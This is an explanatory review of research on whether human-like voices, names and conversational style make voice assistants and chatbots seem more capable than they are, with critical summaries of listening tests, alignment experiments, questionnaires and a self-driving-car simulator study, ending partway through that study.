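# Do human-like voices and names make AI systems seem more capable than they are?

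## The claim, the cues and how perceived capability is measured

Companies often give voice assistants, such as Siri and Alexa, and chatbots, including those built on language models, such as ChatGPT, a natural-sounding voice, a personal name or a habit of writing "I". These features don't change what the product can do. Since the early 1990s, researchers in human–computer interaction have studied whether they change what people *think* it can do. People use that impression to decide which tasks to hand over and which answers to check.

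A conversational user interface (CUI) is any system that people operate by talking or typing to it. In *Embrace your incompetence! Designing appropriate CUI communication through an ecological approach*, Becker, Doyle and Edwards (2022) express the common view that CUIs with "high quality human-sounding voices and human-like names" tend to make people believe a system is "more communicatively capable than current systems prove to be". They ran no experiment for the paper, in which they argue that CUIs should signal their own uncertainty. They cite two earlier works for the claim about voices and names, but only one varied a voice and neither varied a name.

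*Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices* (Cowan, Branigan and colleagues, 2015) mainly tested whether people copy the sentence structures of a computer partner as they copy those of a human one. In a check of the materials before the experiments, 63 listeners heard a robotic, a synthetic or a human voice and rated a computer that would speak that way. They rated the computer as more competent with the synthetic or human voice than with the robotic one. The clips included no names, and there was no working system whose actual ability could be compared with the ratings.

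Doyle, Clark and Cowan (2021), in *What Do We See in Them?*, asked 356 people to rate, from memory, the speech assistant they used most, in order to find the dimensions along which users judge such systems. The study varied neither voice nor name. Siri has a personal name and Google Assistant does not, but comparing their users would not isolate the effect of the name, since the products also differ in voice, device and capability. The support for Becker and colleagues' sentence is in the 2021 paper's literature review, where Doyle and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that human-like design sets high expectations, which users soon find to be wrong. They hedge the point, as Doyle, Edwards and colleagues (2019) did in *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* when they cited the speech researcher Roger Moore's warning that human-like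 voices "may" lead to overestimation. Becker and colleagues (2022) instead wrote "tend to" and included names as well as voices.

The claim about names could still be true. It needs evidence from somewhere else.

The words "current systems" also limit the sentence to the time it was written. Becker and colleagues had in mind assistants that could handle short questions and answers but were generally poor at free conversation. A belief that overestimated a 2022 assistant might be accurate about its successor, even if the voice and name stayed the same.

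### Three cues

A human-like cue is an interface feature that resembles a person but doesn't change what the system can do. Voice is the most studied cue. A bank's phone line reads out the same balance whether its voice is warm and natural or a flat monotone. A "human-like voice" combines several features. *The CogSIS Project* (Clark, Cabral and Cowan, 2018) lists politeness, accent, naturalness and expressivity as separate design decisions, each of which might shape what users assume.

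A familiar example of a human-like name is "Alexa", a woman's name that Amazon's smart speaker answers to instead of a product label. Conversational style is the least clearly defined of the cues. When Siri cannot answer, it may reply "I'm sorry I don't know that one", which is how a person might phrase it but gives the user no more information than a bare error message would. A reply that explained what had gone wrong would be more than a cue, because the user would learn something about the system.

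### Social rules and partner models

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, above all a mind that thinks and feels, to something that is not human. The way a system is described can be enough to change how people anthropomorphize it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. One script compared chatting with a language model to chatting with a caring close friend. Believing that a machine has a mind is different from believing that it is good at its job, since someone can think a chess program plays brilliantly without thinking it has a mind.

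People also treat machines socially without believing that they do. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford, Nass (1992) reported experiments in which people who knew computers well still applied social rules when judging a computer's performance, such as giving praise from others more weight than self-praise. In the best-known of these studies, people were polite to computers, rating one more kindly when that same computer asked for the evaluation. The pattern held with a text-only computer, and participants adamantly denied that they were responding socially.

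Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves also compared educational software that spoke with male and female voices. People considered the "male" computers better teachers of technical subjects and preferred the "female" ones for more personal subjects. This is close to the effect Becker and colleagues describe, in which judgements of ability follow the voice, but the voice does not always raise the rating. People apply human stereotypes to a human voice, and some of those will lower the machine's rating. The politeness result also complicates measurement, because if people are polite to a computer that asks for a rating, part of a high rating may be politeness.

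Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, say more specifically that a speaker has a *partner model*, which Doyle and colleagues define as a "cognitive representation of beliefs about their dialogue partner's communicative ability". The model starts out *global*, a guess that draws on accent, age, looks or the first few words and relies on stereotypes. As the conversation goes on, the speaker uses what they learn to build a *local* model of this particular partner. For example, a tourist who asks a stranger for directions after hearing their London accent is using a global model, and revises it on learning that the stranger moved to the area yesterday.

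Speakers seem to do something similar with machines. In *What's in an accent?* (2019), Cowan, Doyle and colleagues found that people used more American words with an American-accented synthetic voice than with an Irish-accented one. They expected people to revise such assumptions through experience within a dialogue, but said little was known about how this happens with machines.

Sometimes using a system may not change a person's first impression of it at all. Cowan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Branigan and others in which people took turns with a computer to name pictures. Some participants first saw a start-up screen with a 1987 copyright date and an invented magazine review that stressed the program's limits. Others saw the current year and a review that described its technology as sophisticated. The first group reused the computer's words more often, which is a form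 of linguistic alignment, presumably because this seemed safer with a partner they took to be simple. The program understood every description in both groups, but its good performance apparently did not change the belief the screen had created.

In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had participants rate a speech agent before and after playing a picture-naming game with it. Thirty played with a fluent synthetic voice and 26 with one that hesitated, opening its descriptions with "uh" or "um". The two groups gave similar ratings at first, when nobody had yet heard either voice. After the game, ratings of competence and dependability had fallen for the fluent voice but not for the hesitant one. The reason for the fall is unclear. Visible mistakes are an unlikely cause, because the agent consisted of recordings and participants got no feedback on whether they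 had picked the right object. Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited an ambiguous game.

Users can also revise their impressions upward. In *Tailored to you* (2026), users in every condition rated a chatbot as more competent over successive sessions. So a first impression of a machine can be too low, and it is too simple to say that human-like cues always raise expectations and experience always lowers them.

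### What the questionnaires ask

Earlier studies mostly inferred partner models from the words people chose. To ask about these models directly, researchers first had to know what people judge about a talking machine. Doyle and colleagues' 2021 study drew on 21 people who had each asked Siri, Alexa and a member of the research team nine questions, then written down pairs of opposites that described how the three differed. Adding pairs from existing questionnaires brought the total to 401. The researchers cut these to 51, and the 356 users rated their assistant between the two opposites in each pair on a seven-point scale. Principal component analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, left 23 pairs in three clusters: competence and dependability, human-likeness, and flexibility.

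Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) trimmed the list to 18 pairs in *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*. They confirmed the three clusters in new samples and found that people's scores stayed fairly stable over four and twelve weeks.

Studies of robots and agents more often use the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues published in 2009. It has separate five-point scales for human-likeness, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety, so a researcher can check separately whether a cue made a system seem more human and whether it made the system seem more intelligent.

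| Scale | Pairs of opposites that people rate |
|---|---|
| Partner Modelling Questionnaire: competence and dependability | competent–incompetent, dependable–unreliable, capable–incapable, consistent–inconsistent, reliable–uncertain, expert–amateur, efficient–inefficient, precise–vague, cooperative–uncooperative |
| Partner Modelling Questionnaire: human-likeness | human-like–machine-like, life-like–tool-like, warm–cold, empathetic–apathetic, personal–generic, social–transactional |
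| Partner Modelling Questionnaire: communicative flexibility | flexible–inflexible, interpretive–literal, spontaneous–predetermined |
| Godspeed: perceived intelligence | competent–incompetent, knowledgeable–ignorant, responsible–irresponsible, intelligent–unintelligent, sensible–foolish |

The partner-model clusters are only loosely connected. In the 2021 data, the correlation between human-likeness and competence was 0.21, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Users who found their assistant more human-like thought it only slightly more competent. Becker and colleagues cite this work in support of their claim, but the link is rather weak. This does not refute them, because everyone was rating one of a few similar products, which left little room for human-likeness to vary, and Doyle and colleagues draw no conclusion about cause.

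Human-likeness correlated more strongly with flexibility (0.36), which is arguably closer to what Becker and colleagues mean by being able to converse. But the flexibility scale is the shortest, with only three pairs, and the answers to those pairs had low consistency when Jacka and colleagues gave the scale to participants before their game. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of consistency, was 0.53, and researchers commonly want 0.7 or more.

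People's general tendency to anthropomorphise does not seem to drive their partner-model scores. Doyle and colleagues gave 117 people the partner-model items and a standard questionnaire measuring that tendency, and the two sets of scores did not correlate. Researchers can therefore learn little about perceived capability by measuring only anthropomorphism.

Results are also hard to compare across studies because researchers often write their own questionnaires. In one review of speech-interface research that the same team cites, 38 of the 40 papers that used questionnaires to assess user attitudes relied on ones the researchers had built themselves. A half-point gain in "competence" in one study may therefore not mean the same thing as a half-point gain in "intelligence" in another.

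### Rating difference, overestimate, over-reliance

A competence score of five out of seven on any of these scales does not correspond to a share of questions answered correctly, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high. Researchers can use these scales to show a *rating difference*, meaning that people rate a system higher under one cue than under another while its words and actions stay the same. Becker and colleagues make a stronger claim, an *overestimate*, meaning that perceived capability exceeds measured ability.

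Suppose an assistant answers 80 out of 100 factual questions correctly. One group of people hears the answers in a flat voice and guesses, on average, that the assistant will get 60 right. A second group hears the same answers in a natural voice and guesses 72 on average. The natural voice raises the estimate by 12 points and brings it closer to the true score, though both groups still underestimate the assistant.

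If the guesses stay the same but the assistant gets 65 right, the flat-voice group is 5 points too low and the natural-voice group 7 points too high, so the natural voice has led people to overestimate the assistant. If the assistant gets 50 right, both groups overestimate it, and the natural voice widens the error from 10 points to 22. The listeners' answers are identical in all three cases, so a study that doesn't test the assistant cannot settle whether a cue misleads anyone.

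*Over-reliance* is acting on a system's output when that output is wrong, and measuring it requires observing what people do. Suppose people using the first assistant, which gives 20 wrong answers, can either accept each answer or look it up. If both groups accept 9 of the 20, the natural-voice group's higher opinion of the assistant has not led to more errors. If that group accepts 14 while the other accepts 9, the voice has caused extra errors, even though people still think the assistant is less accurate than it is. A study has to count the wrong answers separately, because a group that accepts more answers overall may just be accepting more of the 80 right ones, which is a gain.

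## The same descriptions in a robotic, a synthetic and a human voice

Cowan and colleagues ran their listening test to find computer voices that people would judge differently. They then tested whether those judgements changed how people spoke to the computer. The voice changed people's opinions but had no detectable effect on how they spoke.

### Ratings from eight clips

The 63 listeners were native English-speaking staff and students at two British universities. In an online questionnaire, each heard one voice describe eight objects and rated the imagined computer on 15 seven-point scales, such as "basic" to "advanced".

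Twenty-one people heard a monotone robotic voice from a text-to-speech program for the Mac. Another 21 heard a more natural synthetic voice from Festival, a speech system built at the University of Edinburgh, and the remaining 21 heard recordings of members of the research team. The researchers told everyone, including those who heard a human, that the voice was computer-generated, so a higher rating for the human voice can't come from people thinking they were hearing a person.

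Voice type made a statistically significant difference on 11 of the 15 scales. The exceptions were speed, stability, efficiency and controllability. The table shows five of the 11, using trimmed means, which are averages taken after dropping the highest fifth and lowest fifth of the scores. Higher numbers are more favourable, and 4 is the midpoint. The "capable" scores are reversed here because that scale ran in the opposite direction on the questionnaire.

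| Scale | Robotic | Human-like synthetic | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.69 | 4.77 | 5.31 |
| Advanced | 2.08 | 3.23 | 4.08 |
| Flexible | 2.15 | 3.46 | 4.08 |
| Capable | 4.00 | 4.54 | 5.38 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 4.31 | 5.31 |

Listeners rated the computer with the synthetic voice as significantly more competent, advanced and flexible than the one with the robotic voice. On "capable" and "trustworthy", only the human recording scored significantly higher than the robotic voice. Listeners probably weren't distinguishing between "competent" and "capable", which mean nearly the same thing. The synthetic voice also scored higher than the robotic voice on "capable", by about half a point, and a study with 21 people per group can easily miss a difference of that size. The paper's summary mentions only the scales where the difference was significant, so it makes the evidence that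 a good synthetic voice raises perceived ability look stronger than it is.

With the synthetic voice, the computer scored 3.23 for "advanced" and 3.46 for "flexible", both below the midpoint. Listeners thought it less basic than a computer with a robotic voice, but still fairly basic. Even a real human voice only raised the score to 4.08. There was no working system to compare these ratings with, so we can't tell whether any of them was an overestimate.

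The largest gap between the robotic and synthetic voices was on the scale from "old fashioned" to "up to date", where the computer scored 1.92 with the robotic voice and 3.85 with the synthetic one. This suggests a mundane explanation for the other ratings. Monotone speech sounds like an old computer, and old computers generally do less. A listener could guess the computer's age this way, and often be right, without attributing anything like a mind to it.

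The test conditions probably favoured a large effect. The invitation asked for opinions about computer voices, and listeners had little besides the voice to judge by. With a real assistant, they would also know the brand and have seen it succeed or fail. The test also used only one male and one female voice for each type, so a peculiarity of either, such as being hard to understand, could have affected the result for the whole type.

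### The same voices in a game

Cowan and colleagues then used the voices in a picture game with 42 new participants. Fourteen played with a person, 14 with a computer that had the robotic voice and 14 with one that had the synthetic voice. The player and the partner took turns describing a picture and picking out the one the other had described. An experimenter listened over Skype and played the computer's clips by remote control, so the "computer" never misheard anyone.

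Some of the pictures showed one character giving something to another. English has two ordinary ways to describe such a scene, for example "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber" and "the cowboy offering the robber the banana". The partner used each form half the time. The researchers recorded which form the player used on the next turn to describe a picture with different characters and a different action.

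The researchers expected players to copy most from the partner that seemed least able, because repeating a partner's own phrasing is the safest way to be understood. They therefore predicted the most copying with the robotic voice, less with the synthetic voice and the least with the human partner.

Players copied their partner's wording, using the form with "to" in 75% of their descriptions after hearing it and in 59% after hearing the alternative, a difference of 16 percentage points. The difference was 12 points with the human partner, 15 with the robotic voice and 20 with the synthetic voice. These three figures did not differ significantly in the researchers' analysis, which compared each computer voice with the human partner. The synthetic voice produced more copying than the robotic one, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted.

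This may have been because both forms are common, so players didn't need to think about which one a computer would understand. The researchers therefore ran a second game, with 57 people, in which one form was rare. Players described coloured shapes. Nearly everyone does this with phrases like "the purple circle", but the partner sometimes said "the circle that's purple". The researchers also replaced the synthetic voice with a human recording, again presented as a computer, to make the contrast between the voices as wide as possible.

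Players used the rare form in only 88 of 4,104 descriptions. The copying effect was 1.7 points with a human partner, 1.9 with the robotic voice and 3.9 with the human recording. The differences between partners were again not significant and in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

The groups had only 14 and 19 people, and the rare form was used only 88 times, so both games could have missed a modest effect of voice. But both times the difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted, so there is little reason to think a larger sample would have confirmed the prediction. The players also never filled in the questionnaire about the voices, which other people answered, so it is an assumption that the players thought less of the robotic computer.

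Cowan and Branigan (2015) ran a companion study, *Does voice anthropomorphism affect lexical alignment in speech-based human-computer dialogue?*, on words instead of sentence structures. Speakers very strongly tended to reuse their partner's names for things, and how human the voice sounded made no difference. *Let's Talk about Dialogue*, a later summary of this work, adds that people copied words and structures from computers as much as from humans.

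### Beliefs that did change people's words

Finding no difference between humans and computers is surprising, because earlier experiments had found a large one. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments in which people played a picture-naming game. Some were told that their partner was a person and others that it was a computer, but the partner's responses always came from a script. People repeated the partner's words more when they believed it was a computer, and more again when the researchers presented the computer as less capable. This held for speech as well as typing.

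*Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) gives figures for an experiment of this kind. Players first named an object twice in their own words, such as "bench", and each time saw their partner pick the right picture, so they knew the name worked. The partner then used a name that people rarely choose for that object, such as "seat". When players next had to name it, they switched to the unusual name 67% of the time if they thought the partner was a computer and 15% of the time if they thought it was a person.

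The same review reports that players in the experiment with the two start-up screens afterwards rated the "advanced" computer as more competent than the "basic" one, whose words they had copied more. So a superficial cue can change both what people think of a computer and how they talk to it, though in the 2015 experiments the voice changed only the ratings.

This comparison makes the null result for voice harder to interpret. If the 2015 word game did not detect a difference between a person and a computer, it was unlikely to detect one between two computer voices. The game may have been a poor measure of what players believed about their partners.

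### Why ratings and behaviour can come apart

Cowan and colleagues explain the copying by priming. Hearing a sentence structure activates it in the listener's mind and makes it easier to produce for a while afterwards. This happens whatever the listener thinks of the speaker, so it would lead to equal copying from every voice. The researchers argue that players who chose words based on what the partner could understand would have kept to one form throughout, because the partner always understood both. Instead, players followed the partner's phrasing from turn to turn.

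An earlier typed experiment, described in Branigan and colleagues' review, supports the priming account for sentence structure. It used the same two structures as the cowboy and banana sentences. When the player's picture called for the verb that the partner had just used, people copied the structure more from a "computer" than from a "human". When the verb was different, they copied equally from both. Repeating the verb probably made people notice that they had a choice of structure, and only then could their beliefs about the partner affect it. The verb always changed in Cowan and colleagues' first game, so the game measured the type of copying that depends least on those beliefs.

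Priming explains the results for words less well, since people's choice of words did depend on their beliefs in the 2011 experiments. Players may instead have quickly forgotten their first impression because the partner never made a mistake. Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues found something similar between humans in *Lexical Alignment to Non-native Speakers*. Native English speakers who had no evidence of how well their partner was matching the pictures copied more words from non-native partners than from native ones, while a group that saw such evidence copied equally from both.

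There are two problems with applying this to computers. First, players in the typed games also saw that the computer had understood them, yet they kept copying it more than they copied a person. Branigan and colleagues conclude that people stay cautious about a computer for longer than about a person. Second, Cowan and colleagues found no difference in the partner's effect between the first and second halves of their first game. If a belief created by the voice had faded during play, its effect should have shown up in the first half, unless it disappeared within a few turns.

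The cues also differed in how explicit they were. The basic start-up screen carried the words "Basic version", which made it clear that the program was limited. A player who hears a robotic voice has to infer that the computer is limited, and then that it might not understand an unusual word.

Players' choice of words varied with the computer's accent in *What's in an accent?*, where American names such as "elevator" made up 19% of their descriptions with the US-accented computer and 4% with the Irish-accented one. An American accent is a direct clue that the partner knows the word "elevator". A natural-sounding voice may suggest that a computer is advanced, but that doesn't help a speaker choose between "the purple circle" and "the circle that's purple".

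The accent result also has weaknesses. Only 34 people took part across the human and computer partner conditions, and only seven of the 18 pictures produced usable answers. Two of those seven, the wrench and the elevator, accounted for 26 of the 40 American names. The researchers also told players in advance whether their partner was Irish or American, so the accent itself may not have changed their words.

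Ratings can therefore change without any change in behaviour if the belief is irrelevant to the choice people face, or if a wrong choice has no consequences. Cowan and colleagues point out that misunderstandings had no consequences for their players, and that people might pay more attention to a partner's abilities in a safety-critical conversation or after the partner had made errors. Copying a phrase is also very different from relying too much on a computer. Someone deciding whether to check a computer's answer has to judge how good the computer is, so a voice that makes it seem more capable could matter much more there than in a picture game.

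### Male and female voices

Cowan and colleagues used a male and a female version of each voice, so they could also test whether the apparent sex of the voice affected the ratings. They found no effect across the 15 scales taken together, and no sign that sex mattered more for one type of voice than for another.

Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg, in *Gender Stereotyping's Influence on the Perceived Competence of Siri and Co* (2020), reached the opposite conclusion. They expected people to apply to machines the stereotype that men are more competent. Students at a German university made eight requests to what they thought was a smart speaker hidden in a box. It was an ordinary Bluetooth speaker, through which the researchers played recorded answers in a male or a female synthetic voice. Both groups heard the same answers, including one mistake and one refusal. Students addressed the device as "Computer",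 so a male or female name could not affect the results.

On a seven-point scale, the students rated the male-voiced assistant's competence at 5.33 on average and the female-voiced one's at 4.85. But the analysis included only 23 students, nine in one group and 14 in the other. The *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the voice had no effect, was 0.091. Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg call this significant because they set the threshold at 10%, while most researchers in the field use 5%. The *p*-value also appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. With their test statistic, a two-sided test would give about 0.17. This is weak evidence that male voices make assistants seem more competent, and Cowan and colleagues found no such effect with nearly three times as many people.

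Both results are compatible with a narrower effect that depends on the task, like the one Nass and Reeves found with educational software. Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg cite later work with similar findings. People preferred "female" robots for health care and "male" ones for security, though the robots had the same abilities, and they trusted automated agents more when female agents worked in the home and male agents worked in an office. If the stereotype is about which sex suits which job, a male voice would raise ratings for some tasks and lower them for others. Cowan and colleagues' listeners heard only descriptions of objects, which gave them little reason to think either sex was better suited to the task.

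## Hearing a script instead of reading it

Cowan and colleagues compared one voice with another, while the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley made the more basic comparison between hearing words and reading them.

*The Sound of Intellect* (Schroeder and Epley, 2015) explains why a voice might suggest a thinking mind. Speakers vary their pitch, pace and loudness as they think. Someone explaining a plan may hurry through the easy part, slow down before a difficult point and stress the word that matters most, so a listener hears signs of the thinking as it happens. A transcript records the same thoughts without those signs. Schroeder and Epley compare the way people take a varied voice as a sign of an active mind to the way they take varied movement as a sign of life.

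Earlier research gave the idea some support, because people had guessed a speaker's thoughts and feelings more accurately from hearing the words than from reading them. In their own earlier experiments, the researchers asked some actors to read a speech with "little feeling or life" and others to read it as if they were the real speaker. The first group sounded fairly monotone, and listeners rated them as less thoughtful and reasonable. Variation in pitch was the vocal feature that most strongly conveyed a capacity for thinking. Epley and others had also found that people attribute more of a mind to machines with a human voice, including a simulated self-driving car.

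### Person or computer?

Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, asked people to guess whether a person or a computer had written a speech. In the first of four experiments, a person had written it. Some people read the speech, some heard it, and some watched a video of the speaker with subtitles and no sound. Those who heard the speech guessed "person" more often than those who read it. Those who watched the silent video were not more likely than readers to guess "person".

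In the second experiment, a human voice was added to text written by a computer. People were again more likely to guess that a person had written the text when they heard it than when they read it. This made them less accurate, whereas in the first experiment the voice had made them more accurate because the author really was a person. Someone using a voice assistant is in a fairly similar situation, since they hear a program's words in a human-sounding voice.

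People seem to have been responding to something in the speech itself, because the silent video didn't work as well. A human voice is good evidence that a human was involved somewhere, so in both results listeners may have judged who was speaking instead of who wrote the script. But if that were the explanation, the silent video should have worked just as well, since viewers could see a person.

In the fourth experiment, Schroeder and Epley removed the natural variation in pace and intonation. Listeners were then no more likely than readers to think that a person had written the words, so speech alone is not enough to give that impression. The two psychologists expected this result if varied prosody conveys thinking, but it would also be expected if people have simply learned that computers speak in a monotone. Cowan and colleagues' listeners rated a computer with a robotic voice as old-fashioned,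 and flat delivery may also have suggested a machine here, regardless of what it conveyed about thinking. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

All four experiments measured guesses about authorship, not ratings of ability. Someone can decide that a person wrote a speech and still think the speech is stupid. For some tasks, such as long division, most people would expect more of a computer than of a person. The meaning of the guess has also probably changed since 2016, when computers rarely wrote good prose and "a computer wrote this" may have implied that the text was poor. Many readers now know that language models write fluently.

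### Judging a candidate's intellect

The 2015 paper is a closer test of perceived capability, because its participants rated intellect directly. Schroeder and Epley asked 18 business students at the University of Chicago to pitch themselves to the employer they most wanted to work for. Each student recorded a spoken pitch of about two minutes and wrote another as a letter. Evaluators playing the employer then rated a candidate's competence, thoughtfulness and intelligence compared with an average applicant for the same kind of job. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a score for intellect.

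The table shows how much higher the score was when evaluators heard a pitch than when they read it. The rating scales all spanned ten points.

| Evaluators | What they heard | What they read | Gain from hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum visitors | Candidates' own speech | Transcript of the speech | 1.6 |
| Museum visitors | Candidates' own speech | Transcript of the speech | 0.8 |
| Museum visitors | Candidates' own speech | Candidates' letters | 0.8 |
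| Museum visitors | Actors reading the letters | The letters | 1.0 |
| Online workers | Untrained people reading the letters | The letters | 0.8 |
| Professional recruiters | Candidates' own speech | Transcript of the speech | 2.0 |

The second and third rows come from one experiment, which used the same recordings as the first. The gain over a transcript was half as large when the test was repeated, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. The recruiters' figure is the most striking but the least reliable, because only 39 recruiters took part and they judged just three of the candidates. It is still useful because these recruiters hired from the same business school, and their experience evidently did not prevent the effect. They also said they were more likely to hire the candidates they heard, at 4.7 out of 10 against 2.9 for those they read.

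Another group in the first experiment watched the pitches on video. They rated the candidates' intellect at 1.09, compared with 0.91 for those who only listened, but the difference was not significant. If any extra information about a person made them seem cleverer, the video should have raised the ratings further, since it also showed the candidate's face and gestures.

The experiment with actors is the most relevant to talking machines. Schroeder and Epley told the actors to sound as though they were coming up with the lines on the spot. The actors had not written the letters, so their pauses and stresses only imitated thinking. Listeners still rated the candidate's intellect about a point higher than readers did. People without acting experience produced nearly the same gain, so it did not depend on a trained voice.

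A voice can therefore raise an author's rating without carrying any information about the author. In the first experiment, listeners placed the candidates 0.9 points above an average applicant and readers placed them 0.7 points below. Nobody tested the candidates' intellect, so either group could have been closer to the truth. Schroeder and Epley mostly describe text as hiding a person's mind, and if that is right, the voice corrected an underestimate.

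The candidates did not predict the effect. The business students and a second group of students expected employers to judge their spoken and written pitches about equally, while 40 job seekers from the general public expected to do better in writing. People who don't know that a voice changes how others see them may not allow for it when they judge a machine, though Schroeder and Epley did not test this.

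The larger difficulty is that every speaker was a person, and the evaluators believed they were judging a person. They could assume the speaker was able to think and judge only how well, whereas someone listening to a machine may doubt that it thinks at all.

### Do synthetic voices have the same cue?

Many voice agents resemble the actors more than the candidates. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model writes the reply and a separate text-to-speech component reads it out with little or no information about the conversation. The answer is complete before the speech begins, so a pause cannot come from working it out. If the synthetic voice varies as a person's does, listeners hear a cue that thinking normally produces, but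 thinking did not produce it here.

Listening studies can test whether synthetic voices vary in that way. Three recent ones asked people to tell human speech from synthetic speech.

For *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025) had 75 people in the United States listen to eight voices, half of them synthetic, speaking one short sentence in four emotional tones. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used single sentences from 40 human speakers, 40 invented voices and 40 voice clones, which are synthetic copies of a particular person's voice. Each clone needed only about four minutes of recordings. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded whole conversations between people and nine speech-to-speech systems, including versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and asked 397 listeners whether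 the second speaker was a human or a machine.

| Study | Speech | Synthetic speech judged human | Human speech judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruder and colleagues | One sentence, voices from 2022 | 45% | 86% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Single sentences, invented voices from 2024 | 39% | 72% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Single sentences, voice clones from 2024 | 70% | 72% |
| Li and colleagues | Conversations of 20 to 60 seconds, systems from 2025 | 7–31% | 70% in Chinese, 87% in English |

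Over a single sentence, a good clone passes for human about as often as a real recording. This is partly because Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and used human recordings without stutters or hesitations, so that neither kind of voice had an obvious flaw. The human speakers were also reading aloud, which is easier to copy than conversation. Listeners' judgements depended on which other voices they heard. They called 81% of the human recordings human when they heard them alongside the invented voices, but only 62% of the same recordings alongside the clones.

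The conversations were much easier to identify. To find out why, Li and colleagues had people rate the dialogues on 18 features. The systems scored close to humans for coherence and remembering what had been said, but their rhythm and intonation were mechanically regular, with few well-placed pauses and weak or misplaced stress. These are the cues that matter in Schroeder and Epley's account. The systems also agreed and apologised too much and used rather formal language. Li and colleagues collected these judgements by September 2025, so newer systems may do better.

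Girard and colleagues' more recent study also used conversational speech. Actors improvised customer-service calls, and six commercial text-to-speech systems then spoke the company representative's lines. Listeners heard both versions through a simulated phone line, after the customer's previous remark, and chose which sounded more like a real person. They chose the synthetic voice only 19% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally convincing. A direct comparison is a harder test than judging clips one at a time, so this result is compatible with the good results for clones. But it suggests that commercial voices in late 2026 still sound less human than people do in conversation.

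Other listeners heard the same pairs and chose which agent they would rather talk to. They picked the synthetic voice 36% of the time overall, but they picked the most popular system 49% of the time, about as often as the actors. A voice can evidently be recognisable as synthetic and still be as popular as a human one.

Girard and colleagues also compared the synthetic voices with one another. Listeners preferred to talk to voices with more pitch variation but did not judge them more human, which does not fit neatly with the idea that varied pitch conveys a mind. Voices that spoke faster and paused less often between clauses rated higher on both questions. Perhaps all six systems already varied their pitch enough to avoid sounding robotic, so further variation made them sound livelier but not more human. The pitch result is a correlation, and sounding like a real person is not the same as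 sounding thoughtful, so it doesn't refute Schroeder and Epley. But it is a reason not to assume that more pitch variation makes every voice seem to have more of a mind.

Expectations may also play a part. Bruder and colleagues found that listeners had the most trouble identifying synthetic voices when they thought the voice sounded angry. The researchers speculate that people still expect computers to sound robotic, or at least unemotional. If so, expressive voices may seem human partly because they break that stereotype, and the effect could fade as people get used to them. Li and colleagues found some sign of this, as the listeners most familiar with AI identified the speaker correctly 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar.

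### From sounding human to seeming capable

A voice that sounds less human can still make a good impression. Lavan and colleagues' listeners rated voices for trustworthiness and dominance before learning that some were synthetic. On scales from 0 to 100, the invented voices, which listeners later found less real, scored 58 for both traits, while the human recordings scored 54 for trustworthiness and 40 for dominance. Bruder and colleagues found that human voices were rated more attractive than synthetic ones, at 4.3 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so the impression depends on the trait and on the particular voices.

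Competence is the trait closest to perceived capability. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Lavan and colleagues report that listeners who did not know the speakers rated the clones higher for warmth and competence than the real recordings. For familiar voices, the ratings depended on how closely the clone resembled the person. So a synthetic voice can seem as competent as a human one, and may even seem more so.

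Lavan and colleagues cite the 2015 job-pitch experiments and suggest that synthetic voices can now affect listeners similarly. This is a reasonable inference, at least for short clips, but neither they nor the other teams tested it. These teams compared synthetic voices with human ones, whereas Schroeder and Epley compared a voice with text. A direct test would give people the same machine-produced answers, either spoken or on a screen, tell them that a machine had produced the answers, and ask how capable the machine was.

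In Cowan and colleagues' listening test, the human recording got higher competence ratings than the robotic voice, even though listeners believed it was a computer's voice. This means that knowing the speaker is a machine doesn't cancel the effect of its voice. But the test had no group who read the descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the human voice raising the rating and how much from the robotic voice lowering it.

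## A self-driving car with a name and a voice

Someone who misjudges a self-driving car could be hurt, whereas people in the studies described so far had little to lose by misjudging a speaker. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) used a driving simulator in *The Mind in the Machine* to test whether human-like cues make people trust such a car more. They predicted that a car that seemed able to think would also seem better at driving, much as patients prefer a thoughtful doctor to a thoughtless one.

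### Three cars and a staged crash

The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars. One group drove an ordinary car. The second had an autonomous car, which could control steering and speed when the driver pressed buttons on the wheel. Following a script, an experimenter explained these features, suggested when to use them and described what was about to happen. The third group had the same autonomous car with a name, Iris, and a female identity. Instead of the experimenter, recordings of a human voice delivered nearly the same script at set points in the drive.

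The two autonomous groups practiced briefly, and then everyone drove two courses of about six minutes each, answering questions about the car after the first. Towards the end of the second course, on a rural highway, another vehicle pulled quickly in front of them and hit their right side. The researchers designed this crash to be unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault, and only one person, in the ordinary car, avoided it.

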